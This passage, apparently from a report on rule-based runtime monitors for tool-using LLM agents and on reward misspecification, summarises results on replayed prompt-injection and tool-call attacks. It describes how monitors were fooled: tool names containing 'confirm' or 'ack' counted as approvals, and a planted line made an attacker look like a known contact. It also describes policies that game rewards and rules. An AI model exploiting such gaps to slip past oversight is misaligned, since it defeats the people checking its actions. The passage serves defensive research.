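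They also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 translate the retail policy into formulas. A smaller agent using these formulas scored the same as with the handwritten ones, 100% for conformance and 42.1% for completed tasks. This suggests that the translated rules were not too strict, since overly strict rules would have blocked legitimate work, but it is poor evidence about whether they were too loose, because the customers in this test were not trying to exploit them.

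### Five general rules and 483 attacks

Agent-C's rules were specific to one airline and one shop. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested five general rules on attacks that other researchers had recorded. Each rule forbids one type of risky action unless an approval came earlier. The five types are deleting things, switching off protections, moving money, sending data out, and changing settings or operating devices.

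They replayed runs from three collections. In AgentDojo, attackers hide instructions in material the agent reads, such as emails. STAC contains attacks made up of tool calls that each look harmless on their own. R-Judge contains safe and unsafe records from many settings.

| Recorded runs | Number | Flagged by at least one rule |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, successful attacks on GPT-4o | 1,931 | 70.1% |
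| AgentDojo, ordinary runs | 123 | 29.3% |
| STAC, attacks | 483 | 71.8% |
| R-Judge, unsafe | 301 | 23.6% |
| R-Judge, safe | 270 | 16.3% |

In AgentDojo, the alarm came before the final harmful call in 52.4% of successful attacks, and only at that call in another 17.7%. The rules did badly on R-Judge because most of its harms, such as misinformation and unsafe advice, depend on what the text means rather than on which tool the agent calls.

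The rules raise false alarms in AgentDojo because the user gives only one instruction, at the start. No run contains an approval, so the rule "no payment without approval" flags every payment. On banking tasks, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of ordinary runs. Kekatos and colleagues suggest using the rules to select runs for human review rather than to block actions.

The misses have more varied causes. Many of the 136 STAC attacks that the monitor missed ended in an action outside the five types, such as a change to a calendar or a spam filter. In another missed attack, the agent called a tool named "confirm_for_deletion" and then deleted a record. The monitor treats any call with "confirm" in its name as an approval, so it raised no alarm. An early version had a similar flaw in AgentDojo, where it treated the letters "ack", short for "acknowledge", as a sign of approval.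 Calls to unrelated Slack tools therefore counted as approvals and could silence later alarms. Correcting this and a second naming error raised detection of successful attacks from 61.6% to 70.1%.

Four monitoring programs flagged the same 347 STAC attacks. One uses an algorithm with a computer-checked proof of correctness, and another works by a quite different method. Their agreement is strong evidence that they apply the rule correctly, but since all four used the same rule, it is no evidence that the rule is right.

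### Mistakes that the monitor shares with the reward

A monitor can miss a wrong reward because nobody has written the relevant rule or measured the relevant quantity. The pandemic task of Pan and colleagues shows both problems. The reward left out political cost, and the larger networks imposed strict measures before the public could see an emergency. These policies would have satisfied rules about hospital capacity and the average level of restrictions. The simulator does record infections and restrictions, so an engineer who anticipated this behavior could have written the rule "never use the strictest measures while infections are low". In a real country, political cost also depends on public trust and on how people understand the measures, which a monitor cannot check unless someone records them.

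A rule can also contain the same mistake as the reward. Suppose the engineer requires average speed to stay above 15 metres per second. In the invented example, average speed rose from 22 to 23.8 when the car blocked the ramp, so robustness would rise from 7 to 8.8. The monitor would report a larger safety margin because of the behaviour it is meant to detect.

Even a good rule becomes somewhat less useful once it is part of training. If the engineer penalizes every wait over 60 seconds, the policy may learn to stop for 59 seconds, roll forward a little and stop again. The rule is then part of the written specification, and the policy will learn to exploit its errors along with those in the reward. Agent-C creates a milder form of the same pressure, because the language model keeps proposing calls until one passes.

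One response is to use several rules from independent sources. A traffic engineer, a passenger group and an ambulance service would probably not all forget that cars need to leave the ramp. How much this helps depends on how independent the rules are. Suppose each of two rules misses 30% of bad runs. If the misses are independent, both rules miss 9% of bad runs. If the misses have a correlation of 0.39, the figure Kohli found for errors by language-model judges, both rules miss about 17%. Using more rules also produces more false alarms. Ten independent rules that each flag 5% of good runs would together flag 40% of them.

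Direct evidence would come from an experiment in which one team writes a reward, other teams write rules from the same description of what people want, and the experimenters count how many of the reward's errors the rules expose. The existing evidence is less direct. The best example is the health-care algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness, where a second measure, based on diagnoses and laboratory results rather than bills, exposed the error at once. The results of Kekatos and colleagues also suggest that varied rules help. Their five rules together detected 1,354 of the successful AgentDojo attacks, and the counts for each rule add up to 1,677, so at least 1,031 of the detected attacks, about three quarters, set off only one rule. Most of the benefit came from covering different actions rather than checking the same action twice. But one team wrote all five rules, so the results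 provide little evidence about rules written by independent teams.

### Testing the rules themselves

Engineers can check a specification for vacuity before they rely on it. A rule passes vacuously when the situation it describes never arises. For example, the rule "if a car stops on the ramp, it moves again within 60 seconds" passes in every run in which no car stops. If 299 runs pass but only 10 of them include a stop, one in each, the engineer has 10 relevant observations. The 95% upper bound on the share of stops that last too long is then 26%, rather than the 1% that 299 relevant observations would give. Counting how often the "if" part comes true takes little work and would have exposed the missing approvals in AgentDojo immediately.

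The engineer can apply mutation testing to the rule by making small deliberate changes to it and checking whether the verdicts change. If she deletes a clause and every verdict stays the same, her data never tested that clause. Deleting the approval clause, for example, would leave every AgentDojo verdict unchanged.

She can also mutate the recorded runs, as Kekatos and colleagues did with a banking rule that flags a payment only if the recipient has not appeared in earlier account data. On banking tasks, this rule had a false alarm rate of 24%, compared with 44% for the general rule about moving money, but detection fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. The researchers then planted one line in each flagged run that made the attacker look like an existing contact, and 94% of the alarms disappeared. They repaired the rule so that it counted a name as known only if it came from a lookup the agent had requested,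 and the planted line then had no effect. The weak and repaired rules gave the same results on the original recordings, so collecting more such recordings would not have revealed the weakness.

Changing the car's behaviour is probably the most useful way to test for a wrong reward. The engineer could make the simulated car stop on the ramp, tailgate or crawl, then compute the reward and check the rules for each version. Any version that scores well and passes every rule but looks unacceptable to a person points to a missing requirement. With only the collision rule, the stopped car would have been such a case, and she could have found it before training produced it. Random changes are likely to include a car that stops, but much less likely to include a hack that takes dozens of coordinated steps. Somebody also has to watch the results and recognise what is wrong.
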